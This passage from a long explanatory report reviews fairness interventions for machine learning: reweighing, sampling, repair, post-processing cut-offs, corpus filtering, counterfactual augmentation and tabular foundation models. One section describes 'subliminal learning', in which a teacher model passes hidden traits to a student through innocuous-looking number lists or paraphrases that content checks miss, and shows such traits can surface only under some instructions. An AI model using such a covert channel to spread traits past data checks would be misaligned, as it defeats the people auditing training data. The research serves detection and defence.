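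How accurately a protected attribute can be guessed depends on the dataset. When Ceccon and colleagues trained models to infer it from the other features, the AUC was 0.93 for sex in the census extract but only 0.69 for race in the COMPAS records. Guessing is therefore most reliable where deleting the attribute offers the least protection. Where guessing is unreliable, the company could ask a random sample of people to state their group, to measure the real gap and how much the guesses distort it.

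## What happens when models are trained on treated data

Equal rates of favourable outcomes in a training set are of little use unless they carry over to models trained on it. To test this, researchers train the same kind of model on treated and untreated versions of a dataset, then compare the two models' predictions for people who were not in the training data. The disparity between groups is usually smaller when the model is trained on treated data, but the size of the reduction depends on the treatment, the model and the dataset.

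### Measuring the data and measuring the model

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* introduced FairPrep, a benchmarking tool that first measures the treated data and then trains a model on them. These are the impact ratios of the labels in three datasets after four treatments:

| Dataset | Untreated | Reweighing | Disparate impact remover | Optimized pre-processing | Zemel and colleagues' representation |
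|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census extract | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.360 | 0.816 | 0.601 |
| COMPAS | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.788 | 0.906 | 0.786 |
| German credit | 0.897 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.927 | 1.000 |

Reweighing produces a ratio of 1 by design, and the disparate impact remover has no effect on the ratio because it does not change the labels. The paper concludes that the remover cannot correct entrenched disparities by itself, but a ratio calculated from unchanged labels could not have revealed an improvement. Testing the remover requires training a model on the repaired features. Feldman and colleagues did this, and their models' predictions met the 80% rule after full repair.

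A good ratio can also come from useless data. In these tests, Zemel and colleagues' method changed the labels as well as the features. It reached a ratio of 1.000 on the German data by marking all 1,000 applicants as good risks, when only 700 were. In the COMPAS records, it cut the number of favourable labels from 2,795 to 161.

The paper presents one case of a trained model, logistic regression on the census extract, with and without reweighing. It varies the cut-off score for a favourable prediction from 0.01 to 0.99. Without reweighing, the disparities varied widely with the cut-off. With it, most of them stayed closer to zero, and balanced accuracy was about the same. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one type of model on one dataset.

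### How much parity reaches the model

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, trained three kinds of model on five datasets: logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They held back a quarter of each dataset for testing. On the census extract, the results for the three models fell in these ranges:

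| Training data | Impact ratio of the predictions | Women's true positive rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.32–0.33 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Reweighed | 0.56–0.63 | 1.25–1.31 |
| Uniformly sampled | 0.48–0.60 | 1.09–1.29 |
| Preferentially sampled | 0.92–1.12 | 1.61–1.77 |

Reweighing brings the ratio in the labels to 1, but the ratio in the models' predictions moved only between a third and a half of the way there. This is probably because men and women still differ in features that predict the outcome, such as working hours. Differences of this kind also left the crude hiring model unchanged.

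Preferential sampling, which concentrates on borderline cases, gets much closer to parity. The same pattern appears when all five datasets are counted together. Cavus and Yardimci treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable, and these are the numbers of acceptable results among the 15 combinations of dataset and model:

| Training data | Acceptable impact ratio | Acceptable ratio of true positive rates |
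|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 6 | 12 |
| Reweighed | 8 | 12 |
| Uniformly sampled | 8 | 14 |
| Preferentially sampled | 14 | 11 |

All six successes without treatment came from two datasets that had little disparity to begin with. Of the nine combinations that needed correcting, reweighing fixed two and preferential sampling fixed eight.

### Equal selection, unequal mistakes

The census results also show that pursuing parity can move models further from equalized odds. Models trained on the untreated data identified high earners of both sexes at similar rates. After preferential sampling, high-earning women were at least 60% more likely than high-earning men to receive a favourable prediction.

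Some of this is unavoidable, because high incomes are more common among the men in these data. A model that ranked everyone perfectly and selected the top 20% of each sex would find all the high-earning women but only about two thirds of the high-earning men, so women's true positive rate would be about 1.5 times men's.

Parity and equal true positive rates can also improve together. In Cavus and Yardimci's data on home equity credit, untreated models gave positive predictions about 1.7 times as often to people with less than 15 years of credit history as to people with more. (This would be strange for loan approvals, so a positive prediction may mean a bad risk here.) Reweighing reduced that ratio to 1.12–1.26, and the ratio of true positive rates from 1.22–1.33 to 0.93–1.00. Both ratios had started well above 1, so lowering them improved both measures. In the census data, the true positive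 rates were nearly equal at the start, and raising women's rate of favourable predictions widened the gap between them.

A developer should therefore measure error rates before and after treatment, even if the aim is demographic parity.

Cavus and Yardimci focused mainly on recourse, the changes a rejected person would have to make to be accepted. For up to 50 rejected people in each group, they searched for a similar record the model would accept and measured how far away it was. On average, reweighing increased the extra distance for the disadvantaged group from 0.0076 to 0.0121, even though it generally improved parity. They suspect that reweighing moves the model's decision boundary into regions where the data contain few people from that group, but they did not test this. Both gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, so the finding is better evidence that parity does not guarantee equal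 recourse than that reweighing does serious harm.

### The same data in different models

A data producer cannot choose the consumer's model, so an average over several models can be misleading. In Cavus and Yardimci's Taiwanese credit data, reweighing brought logistic regression closer to parity, raising its impact ratio from 0.57 to 0.78, but moved a random forest slightly further away, lowering its ratio from 0.69 to 0.67.

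Sohn and colleagues tested this variation because their task-tailored method is meant for cases where the producer doesn't know which models consumers use. They used the census extract and two newer sets of American census records, one for predicting employment and one for predicting public health insurance. In the newer sets, the groups were people with and without a disability. They trained five kinds of model on each treated dataset: a random forest, a linear classifier with extra features, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a neural network and gradient boosting. They repeated everything five times.

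Their method generally gave a slightly better combination of accuracy and parity than four competitors, including reweighing. The competitors' results depended more visibly on the model:

- Reweighing did well with gradient boosting but worse than the task-tailored method with the other models. Nearest-neighbour classifiers cannot use weights at all without changes to the algorithm. Reweighing also has no setting for accepting a little more disparity in return for accuracy.
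- A method called FairRR, which changes labels at random with carefully chosen probabilities, worked well with gradient boosting and the linear classifier but failed badly with nearest neighbours.
- A method that generates synthetic records with a neural network lost more accuracy in most cases, and its results varied more between runs.

The task-tailored method did not eliminate the variation. Its results tended to be more consistent across models than FairRR's, but only about as consistent as those of methods that treat the data without a particular task in mind. Gradient boosting was the model that made the results less consistent, and the theory does not cover it. Because gradient boosting is among the most accurate and widely used methods for tabular data, a guarantee that works best without it excludes many likely users of the treated data.

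Sohn and colleagues also tested whether changing the labels helps when an outcome is hard to predict. The insurance data were the hardest of the three, with an AUC of about 0.73 before treatment. A neural network had an AUC of 0.715 when the method could make only slight changes to the features, and 0.804 when it could also change the labels. With the labels changed, accuracy and parity also varied less between the five models. But they measured the higher AUC against the changed labels, so it doesn't show that the network became better at predicting who had insurance.

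### Luck in the split

Researchers usually divide a dataset at random into records for training and records for testing. A different division can produce a different result, particularly for fairness. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, showed this with the German credit data. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. They repeated this with 10,000 different splits. The accuracy of each method varied, and the gap in true positive rates between age groups varied more.

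Fairness measures are less stable than accuracy because they depend on fewer people. Suppose a test set of 200 people includes 40 women who repaid their loans. If the model wrongly rejects one more of these women, its accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but the women's true positive rate falls by 2.5 points. In Cavus and Yardimci's test on the German data, only 14 of the 200 test records were for rejected people from the disadvantaged group.

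Averaging over ten folds helps less than it seems to, because any two of the ten models share most of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes. Barrainkua and colleagues correct for this by scaling down the number of observations:

effective observations = total observations ÷ (1 + (number of folds − 1) × correlation between folds)

A common estimate of the correlation is one divided by the number of folds, or 0.1 here. The 1,000 German records then count as about 526 independent ones. Barrainkua and colleagues use the reduced counts to calculate a range of plausible values for accuracy and disparity together. A user comparing two treatments first decides which differences are too small to matter, then estimates the probability that the treatments are equivalent in practice. This is a better basis for a decision than a table of averages, especially for an employer with as few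 records as the German bank.

### Results across 44 datasets

Simson and colleagues assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with between 118 and 3.2 million records each. Many of the datasets have several protected attributes, so combining each dataset with different attributes gave 136 test cases. For each case, they split the data randomly five times. On each split, they trained a logistic regression model without treatment and seven models with different fairness methods, for a total of 5,440 models.

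Two of the methods, the disparate impact remover and Zemel and colleagues' representations, were pre-processing methods. Many interventions changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01 compared with the untreated model. When fairness improved meaningfully, accuracy often fell. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed between datasets. Zemel and colleagues' method tended to rank well, but it sometimes failed to produce usable data because training did not settle on a solution or everyone received the same label.

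To find out what makes a dataset difficult, Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict each method's effect on equalized odds from the characteristics of the data. For all seven methods, one influential characteristic was how accurately the protected attribute could be predicted from the other features. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable labels mattered for some methods and hardly at all for others. A data producer could therefore learn something by running a test like Bob's before choosing a treatment. However, FairGround does not include reweighing, massaging or sampling, so its results provide little evidence about the simplest methods.

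### Treating synthetic data

*Where to Intervene?* tested reweighing in a setting close to the data producer's. It used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's record has much influence on what is released. Under this restriction, a program learned the patterns in the original records and then generated artificial records. The researchers used four datasets, three about real people and one simulated, with twelve levels of privacy, three kinds of model and 20 random repetitions. They always tested the models on held-back original records.

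Reweighing was the most stable of the three pre-processing methods. It reduced the parity difference with a moderate loss of accuracy, but barely reduced the gap in true positive rates. The disparate impact remover gave almost the same results as no treatment. Zemel and colleagues' method often brought both gaps close to zero, but greatly reduced accuracy. On the COMPAS records, it occasionally removed one of the two outcomes altogether, so no model could be trained.

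Weaker privacy protection made the synthetic data more useful for prediction, but it hardly changed how the pre-processing methods compared with the alternatives. A producer therefore can't expect better data to make a poor treatment work well. The choice of program used to generate the synthetic data was more important. With a second program, accuracy stayed well below that of models trained on the original data, even when privacy protection was weak.

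### Changing the training or the decisions instead

The same experiments compared pre-processing with the other two stages. The researchers scored every model by its distance from perfect accuracy and zero disparity, then compared the best method from each stage under identical conditions. Post-processing beat pre-processing in 72.8% of 11,088 comparisons, and beat in-processing in 79.2%. Its average lead over pre-processing was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores covered two measures of disparity, the parity difference and the gap in true positive rates. Taken as a whole, the fairness methods increased a third measure, the gap in overall accuracy between groups, more often than they reduced it.

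The strongest evidence for post-processing comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023). Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets with up to 2.3 million records. They tested whether any method achieves equalized odds with less loss of accuracy than the simplest one, which is to train the most accurate model available and then give each group its own cut-off score.

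In earlier comparisons, one method could look better than another because it started from a better model or because the two had stopped at different levels of disparity. Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem with what they call unprocessing. For each model, including those trained for fairness, they chose the group cut-offs that made it as accurate as possible without regard to fairness, which showed how good its underlying scores were. To address the second problem, they took the model with the best scores and adjusted its cut-offs to reach every level of disparity.

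On every dataset, that single model matched or beat all the others within the margin of error. Cruz and Hardt call the results of the two pre-processing methods "lacklustre". Zemel and colleagues' representations achieved low disparity but lost a lot of accuracy. The other method, a correlation remover, removes linear relationships between the features and the protected attribute. On two of the five main prediction tasks, the model with the best scores had learned from data treated this way. The treatment had not damaged the scores, but the cut-offs still equalized mistakes better than the treatment did.

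A 2016 proof by Hardt, Price and Srebro explains this result. If a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best way to achieve equalized odds. Other researchers have constructed exceptions, but none appeared in these datasets. The result covers only equalized odds, and Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing or sampling, so it doesn't show that cut-offs are also better for demographic parity. Exact equality can require deciding some cases at random, but allowing a gap of a few points can make this unnecessary.

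In-processing has the advantage that training can balance accuracy and fairness directly. Sohn and colleagues found that two in-processing methods did slightly better than their own. But Ferrara points out that such methods are tied to particular kinds of model. Together, the experiments give little reason to prefer pre-processing if one can intervene at any stage.

### Which methods need the model

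Many people who want to reduce a disparity don't have that freedom. The methods require different kinds of access:

| Method | What the user must control | Protected attribute needed for each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, reweighing, sampling | The training data, with someone willing to train on them | No |
| Repair and task-tailored pre-processing | The training data and every new record | Usually |
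| In-processing | The training procedure | Usually not |
| Separate cut-offs | The final decisions, with access to the model's scores | Yes |

A credit bureau that sells data can use only the first two rows, so it can't get the better results of separate cut-offs. An employer that rents screening software can set its own cut-offs if the software shows scores. If the software shows only "accept" or "reject", one of the methods in *Where to Intervene?* still works, because it reverses some decisions at random, with probabilities that differ by group.

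To set the cut-offs or probabilities for equalized odds, the employer needs a sample of people whose group and true outcome it knows, but it usually lacks outcomes for the people it rejected. The approach may also be illegal, because the American statute that forbids employers to adjust test scores by race or sex also forbids them to use different cut-offs. Pre-processing may then be the better choice despite its weaker results, because relabelling, reweighing and sampling produce a model that applies the same rule to everyone.

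### What the experiments leave out

The census extract is from 1994, and the German credit records are from 1973 to 1975. Encoding errors in the German data make it impossible to recover each applicant's sex. Cruz and Hardt excluded these records for that reason, and because there are only 1,000 of them. They also excluded the COMPAS data, in which other researchers had found measurement errors and features that reveal the outcome being predicted. The German credit and COMPAS data remain in recent benchmarks, including FairPrep. FairGround is broader, but nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States.

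Most of the evidence also concerns tabular data, which *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) describes as the most studied case. The paper cites an evaluation of image models in which fairness methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making performance worse for every group. This would look like an improvement if measured by a parity difference or a gap in true positive rates. Tests of a treatment should therefore report each group's results as well as the difference between them.

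These benchmarks usually treat the recorded labels as correct, so a model scores lower when it disagrees with a biased decision. They also test on records from the same source as the training data. Hort and colleagues warn that results on public datasets might not transfer to real applications, where applicants change, staff overrule the model and someone has to keep preparing the inputs correctly. None of the comparisons above tracked a model after it was put into use.

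Developers nevertheless use these methods. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined GitHub projects that use fairness software. Pre-processing was the most common approach, used in 37.9% of them, and resampling alone accounted for 20.7%. But researchers have written more about in-processing. The difference probably has more to do with ease of use than performance, since resampling takes a few lines of code and works with any model. The large comparisons by Cruz and Hardt and by Simson and colleagues did not test resampling.

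## Large pretrained models whose training data are withheld

Most of the experiments so far trained a model from scratch on the treated data alone. Many companies now start from a base model, which a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Alibaba has already trained on an enormous collection of text, called the corpus. This first stage of training is called pretraining. A customer can then fine-tune the base model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, or leave its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and include some examples in each input.

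Either way, the fifth premise of the argument for treating the data fails, because the model also learns from other data. Suppose the employment bureau fine-tunes a language model on 5,000 old applications, balanced so that men and women have equal hiring rates in every job type. These records don't train the model to favour men. But the base model learned from millions of pages in which most engineers are men, and fine-tuning changes those associations only as far as the bureau's examples require. If hardly any of the 5,000 applicants mention a women's football team or a career break to raise children, the model may still treat such details as it did before fine-tuning. The bureau also can't check how those details appeared in the original training data.

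### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might publish about their main models. Twenty concern data, including where the company got them, how it processed them and which languages they contain. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data were among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

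The fall is partly due to new questions and newly covered companies in the index, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had released before. Publishing a model's weights doesn't solve the problem. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba do this for their main models, and they averaged only 30. Their customers can download a model and examine every weight without finding out what text it was trained on.

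The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*.

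Developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that there was no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes an exhaustive search that found five summaries from any developer by 12 January. *Enforcement day is here!*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, reports that its researchers had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 missing when enforcement began. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had published theirs, but on pages that were hard to find. The total has since reached 80, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which still finds many vague or incomplete. The AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

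Even a good summary would be of limited use to the bureau. It might show that a developer collected news sites and discussion forums, but the bureau would need the text itself to count how often the corpus describes engineers as women.

### What a developer can do to a text corpus

The developer does have the text, and can filter it, rebalance it or add altered copies of sentences.

Filtering removes documents that seem offensive or badly written. For example, Google's researchers built C4, a collection of web pages, by dropping every page that contained a word on a list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White American English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned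 gay or lesbian people, although many of those pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

Quality filters can have a similar bias. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to American high school newspapers. It favoured those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

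*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that filtering and similar measures reduced toxic output but made models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and in their dialects. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on differently prepared corpora. Removing toxic text made the models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognising it. A filter intended to protect a group can therefore leave the model with less to learn from about that group and less able to detect abuse directed at it.

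Rebalancing means repeating some documents and dropping others, much like the sampling methods for tables. It is harder with text because a web page has no column for sex or race. The developer has to guess these for each page's author and the people it describes, and wrong guesses distort the balance. A corpus with as many articles about female politicians as male ones could also still treat them differently, for example by discussing the women's clothes and the men's policies.

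Counterfactual augmentation changes the associations directly. The developer copies sentences and swaps the words that indicate a group:

- **Original:** "The nurse said she would be late."
- **Copy:** "The nurse said he would be late."

If a corpus has 900 sentences that call a nurse "she" and 100 that call a nurse "he", adding a swapped copy of each gives 1,000 of both. But swapping can produce false statements. "She developed diabetes during her second pregnancy" becomes "He developed diabetes during his second pregnancy", which is medically wrong for almost all men, and a sentence about women winning the right to vote becomes historically false. The correct swap can also depend on grammar, since "her" should become "him" in "I called her" but "his" in "I called her doctor". Swapping also misses proxies for sex, such as a page that describes someone as a netball captain, when they contain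 no gendered word.

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that augmentation during pretraining weakened the links between gender and occupation with little loss of accuracy. The evidence is less clear for augmentation applied to an existing model. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2022) compared it with other techniques and found that when scores on tests of stereotyping improved, the models often became worse at predicting text in general. This makes the improvement hard to interpret, because a model that predicts all sentences badly will also show less preference for the stereotyped ones.

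### Treating the fine-tuning data

A customer can use the same techniques on its own examples. Two early papers disagree about how much this achieves.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied language models that predicted people's occupations from their biographies or flagged toxic comments. Reducing bias in the base model before fine-tuning did little to reduce disparities afterwards. Bias in the fine-tuning data, which may be the only data a customer controls, explained those disparities better. However, simple changes to how often groups and labels appeared together in that data also had little effect on a pretrained model.

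Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that fine-tuned image models inherited bias from the base model, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with almost no loss of accuracy.

Both papers treat the fine-tuning data as important, but they differ on whether bias in the base model carries over and whether simple rebalancing is enough. Part of the difference may come from the type of data. An image dataset can be balanced by choosing different pictures, whereas a biography reveals gender through many words, so changing the frequency of a few leaves the other clues in place.

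A newer experiment supports neither side strongly. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1, one of Meta's language models, on stories and computer code written by an ordinary model, with all references to the relevant groups removed. They then asked it questions that the accompanying text didn't answer, such as who had probably committed a crime, so the correct reply was "unknown". The score for stereotyped answers fell by 3 to 8 points on average, but it rose by 0.9 points in a separate control with ordinary creative writing. Harmless fine-tuning data can apparently reduce a base model's stereotyping a little, but a customer shouldn't rely on it.

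The bureau should therefore still balance its applications, then test the fine-tuned model on realistic cases instead of assuming that the model is now balanced too.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Customers increasingly fine-tune on text that another model wrote, which creates a further problem. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" model through data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely repeated the original procedure:

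1. They instructed the teacher to love a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal. It often named the teacher's favourite much more frequently than before.

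Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student having started from the same weights. The instruction to love cats slightly changes everything the teacher produces, including its numbers. Training the student to produce similar numbers moves its weights in a direction that also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

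Pre-processing is difficult because these data contain no people. There are no groups for reweighing to compare and no features for repair to adjust, and a filter for offensive words would find nothing to remove.

Later work has tested more closely when the effect occurs, with partly conflicting results. One condition is the fine-tuning method. Many customers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, because this is much cheaper than changing all the weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained. It finds that adapters, and penalties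 that discourage large changes to the model, can make the effect strong, and that adding more data also strengthens it.

Whether a model shows an acquired trait can also depend on the instructions it is given. Nief and colleagues trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With the same standard introductory instructions as in training, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Without those instructions, it mentioned them in only 12.9%. A company that tests a model under one set of instructions and uses it under another could therefore miss an acquired trait.

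The third condition, that teacher and student must be the same model, now looks too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small language models, mainly versions of one called Pythia. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparable student trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

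| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models is thus possible but usually weak. The strongest cases in Pythia often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger models from the OLMo and Qwen families. The rate at which Qwen students chose dogs, for instance, fell from 10.1% to 5.2% after training on numbers from an OLMo model that favoured dogs. The two results are compatible if the effect between unrelated models is small and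 appears only under some settings, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings and looked for any effect. They also produced transfer with full fine-tuning, which suggests that changing all the weights is not a reliable defence.

They also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, this preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer, so the teacher's preference for certain numbers carried much of the signal. In OLMo, it preserved only 5% to 36%, and the order and context of the numbers presumably carried the rest.

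The effect occurs with ordinary text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Checking the content of the text would not have revealed the problem. The paper suggests recording which model produced the data and testing that model for unwanted traits, which is sensible advice for anyone who buys synthetic data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and blocks the transfer without harming task performance, demonstrated on a Qwen model.

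Most of this research concerns models' favourite animals, which are harmless and easy to measure. Cho and colleagues found that social stereotypes can also pass from a teacher model to a student model through data that never mention the stereotyped groups, and that the effect is stronger when both models belong to the same family.

### Models that learn from a table of examples

Tabular foundation models are a simpler case, because the customer supplies every real record about the task. The model is pretrained on a huge number of tables. An employer then gives it a table of past applicants and their outcomes, along with a new applicant's details, and it predicts the new applicant's outcome immediately, without changing its weights. The employer can apply bias-removal methods to the examples in its table but not to the pretraining data.

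One leading model, TabPFN, was pretrained on artificial tables generated by random cause-and-effect relationships. The tables contain no real men or women, so the model can't have learned stereotypes from them. Training on cause and effect might also make it less reliant on misleading correlations. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) found that TabPFN was accurate and handled an artificial misleading feature fairly well, but that its advantages in fairness were moderate and inconsistent.

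TabPFN's pretraining on artificial tables gave little protection when certain people were systematically missing from the examples it was given. Liu and colleagues took 500 census records and removed most of the women who worked long hours, to imitate women who are reluctant to report their income. Compared with a complete sample of the same size, TabPFN's parity difference, averaged over sex and race, rose from 16 to 23 points. The difference for a random forest rose from 12 to 16 points.

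Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested three treatments of the examples: choosing equal numbers from each group, applying a correlation remover like the one Cruz and Hardt tested, and choosing only people whose group was hard to guess. They couldn't use reweighing because these models don't accept weights.

For the last treatment, the researchers set aside a fifth of the data to train a predictor of the protected attribute. For each remaining person, the predictor gives a set of possible groups that should include the right one at least 95% of the time. The researchers leave out anyone whose set contains only "man" or only "woman", because that person's features reveal their sex, and keep anyone whose set contains both.

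These are the results for TabPFN on 2018 census data from Alabama, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000. The last column gives the model's accuracy when the researchers asked it to predict sex instead of income:

| Treatment | Accuracy | Parity difference | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy in guessing sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 14.2 points | 5.5 points | 77.2% |
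| Equal numbers of men and women | 81.0% | 14.1 points | 5.4 points | 77.1% |
| Correlation remover | 81.4% | 26.8 points | 27.4 points | 100% |
| Only people whose sex is hard to guess | 80.1% | 8.9 points | 3.3 points | 51.3% |

Using equal numbers of men and women in the examples made almost no difference, since the men still had higher incomes. The correlation remover nearly doubled the disparity because it accidentally revealed everyone's sex. It shifts each feature by one fixed amount for men and another for women, so that the averages match. If the groups are the same size and men work 6.3 hours a week more on average, it subtracts 3.15 hours from every man's figure and adds 3.15 to every woman's. If the original hours were whole numbers, every man's figure now ends in .85 and every woman's in .15. Logistic regression can't use that pattern to tell men from women, but a more capable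 model can.

Kenfack and colleagues confirmed this by treating only the examples and leaving the new people's records unchanged. TabPFN's accuracy in guessing sex fell to 53.8%, and the disparity was lower than with no treatment. They recommend this version for tabular foundation models. With full repair, by contrast, new applicants' records must go through the same treatment as the training data.

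Choosing people whose group was hard to guess reduced the parity difference in seven of the eight datasets, although several of the reductions were small compared with the variation between runs. In the older census extract, the difference fell from 17.0 points to 5.5, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%. In the public health insurance data, the difference started at only 1.8 points and rose slightly, while accuracy fell by about three points. The method discards many examples, which is a serious drawback for an employer that has few.

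The developer can also build fairness into pretraining, as Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) did with a small model called FairTFM in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*. They chose a random column in each artificial table to act as the protected attribute, then used adversarial training so that the model's internal encoding of each person would reveal as little as possible about that attribute. The customer marks the protected attribute in the examples but doesn't need to know it for new applicants.

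They compared the models on 120 tasks from American census data, covering sex, age and race:

| Model | Accuracy | Parity difference | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 9.8 points |
| Gradient boosting | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 9.7 points |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 9.4 points |
| FairTFM, mild setting | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 6.5 points |
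| FairTFM, strong setting | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points |

The newest ordinary models were the most accurate and had the largest parity differences, but they were only slightly less fair than gradient boosting. FairTFM reduced the disparities much more. A model of the same small design without the fairness training was about as accurate as the mild version, so FairTFM's lower accuracy is partly due to its size. FairTFM was not always better than older models retrained with fairness constraints for a specific task, especially when the groups were defined by age.

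An employer can choose a model like FairTFM if a developer offers one. With an ordinary model whose weights are fixed, the employer can only choose or alter the examples. The failure of the correlation remover shows why the employer should measure the disparity in the model's predictions before relying on them.

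## What outsiders can check when the model and data are closed

An employer that rents a model can at least measure the disparity in its own applicants' results. Regulators, researchers and rejected applicants usually start with less. What they can find out depends on which part of the system someone lets them examine. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the kinds of access an auditor might have, an auditor being anyone who checks a system against set criteria:

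| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which groups are missing, how the labels differ between groups, and whether other features reveal the group | How the finished model treats anyone |
| Training procedure | What the developer optimized, and whether it used a fairness method | How the finished model treats anyone |
| Black-box access | How this particular model responds to inputs the auditor chooses | Why it responds that way, and how it treats kinds of people the auditor didn't try |
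| The model's internals | What information the model uses internally, and how each component behaves | Whether the training records were accurate, and whom they left out |

Reading the training procedure can reveal a bad design early. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking of posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. An auditor who had read the weights in 2017 could have asked Facebook to justify them, but could not have worked out their effect without seeing the ranking in use.

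Access to the internals, often called white-box access, includes the model's weights and the ability to fine-tune it. An auditor can then repeat Bob's test inside the model by training a predictor to guess each person's sex from the model's internal encoding. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that white-box access also lets auditors study components separately, such as a filter that screens the model's outputs. The paper calls access to documents, code and training data "outside-the-box" access, which an auditor may not receive even with full access to the weights.

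### The same data, different models

The training data can't settle how a model behaves because many different models fit the same records about equally well. Here are two rules for the ten job applicants:

| Rule | Correct predictions | Gap by sex | Gap by ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject applicants for education jobs and accept everyone else | 9 of 10 | 60 points | 33 points |
| Reject non-native applicants with a university degree and accept everyone else | 9 of 10 | 20 points | 75 points |

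Training only for accuracy doesn't favor either rule. An auditor who had only the table of applicants couldn't tell which rule the bureau was using or which group had more reason to complain.

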